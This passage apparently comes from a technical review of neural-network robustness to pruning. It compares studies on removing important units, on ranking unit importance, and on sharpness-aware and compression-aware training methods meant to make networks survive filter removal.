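The networks that used their units more evenly withstood random deletion better, even though about a third of random deletions in the concentrated networks would have hit nearly unused units. The concentrated networks could lose more units to pruning. Sager and colleagues also removed units one at a time and measured the change in the score for the correct answer. On a scale where 1 means that every unit matters equally, the concentrated networks measured 0.42 and the more even networks 0.80. These results support both halves of the prediction, but the comparison used random and single removals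 in a small network, not highest-first removal in an image classifier.

Two other studies removed a network's strongest connections or neurons but did not compare penalties. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) reports that networks trained with few connections often fell to their minimum accuracy after losing the strongest 3% to 10% of those connections. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), removing the top 10% of neurons by absolute weight reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 to about chance, and 20 epochs of retraining did not help. The networks recovered after losing neurons from any other weight range.

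That failure to recover is the clearest sign so far that retraining cannot always make up for a bad choice of filters. It is also odd, because an untrained ResNet with 10% fewer filters should learn CIFAR-10 well above chance in 20 epochs. The removal may have blocked the signal somewhere or left the network unable to train, rather than deleting knowledge that the other neurons could not relearn.

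### When importance scores stop working

A test that removes the highest-ranked units first also needs a ranking that identifies the important units, and some training methods can make that harder. Amjad and colleagues ranked units in fully connected networks by three measures, averaging results over at least 35 networks in each case. They classed each ReLU unit's output as active or inactive, then calculated its entropy, its mutual information with the class, and a form of selectivity that compares the output's distribution for one class with its overall distribution.

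In networks trained with weight decay or dropout, mutual information and selectivity were generally useful for ranking the importance of units within a single layer. Removing high-ranked units did more damage than removing random ones, and removing low-ranked units usually did less. In networks trained with both batch normalisation and dropout, the rankings made little difference. These networks were also less damaged by random removal.

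Amjad and colleagues suggest that the combination makes the deeper layers so redundant that the choice of which units to remove hardly matters. The measures may also score units too similarly to distinguish between them. If normalisation comes just before the ReLU and the learned shifts stay small, most units are active on roughly half the images. A unit active on 40% of images has an entropy of 0.97 bits, compared with 1 bit for a unit active on 50%, so small differences would decide the ranking. Shapley values or leave-one-out scores, which measure damage directly, could show which explanation is right.

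Even a precise measure of single units can miss what they do together. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two binary units where the class is 1 if exactly one of them is active. Each unit alone has zero mutual information with the class, but together they determine it.

### Training networks to survive removal

Several recent methods aim to make a network less sensitive to changes in its weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for a flat minimum, a set of weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. It minimises

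max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε),

where w is the list of all the weights and ρ limits the size of the change. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

Removing a filter is a much larger change, because setting all its weights to zero moves the network by the length of the filter's weight vector. If that length is 1 and ρ is 0.05, the move is 20 times as long as the largest change SAM uses. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar limit with random noise in the weights. SAM gave the best results when the noise was weak, but its gradients vanished when the researchers used it to train for stronger noise. Training with random noise worked better when that noise was stronger than the noise later added to the network's weights. The same may be true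 of filter removal, but these experiments did not test it.

He and Chen (2026), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, also argue that flatness in the weights does not guarantee robustness to removal. Their method gives each filter or weight a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies it. They add random noise to the masks and penalise the difference between the network's predictions under two noisy versions:

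stability loss = average of ‖p₁(x) − p₂(x)‖²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sets of class probabilities for image x. Only the masks change at this stage, so the method chooses which filters to keep and does not train the filters to cope with losses. He and Chen then remove the rest and fine-tune the network. Their main goal is robustness to changes in the image, such as a different facial expression, and they report improvements of up to 42% on that measure.

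Other methods do adapt the weights to pruning. *SAFE* (2025) combines sparsity with a search for flat minima. It also describes two earlier approaches. Compression-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low after a single round of pruning, and a version of SAM makes larger changes to the least important weights. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) argues that a fixed ρ becomes less effective as pruning proceeds. Like targeted dropout, these methods prepare a network to lose its least important parts, but may leave it just as dependent on the others.

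Protecting the most important filters might require a penalty on uneven importance. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, made it possible to penalise Shapley values during training, but for a network's inputs instead of its filters. They used a special architecture that calculates the values each time it processes an image. Ordinary convolutional networks don't do this, and Ghorbani and Zou's method would take far too long to repeat throughout training. A faster estimate for one layer at a time, like the one Ancona and colleagues used, might make such a penalty practical.
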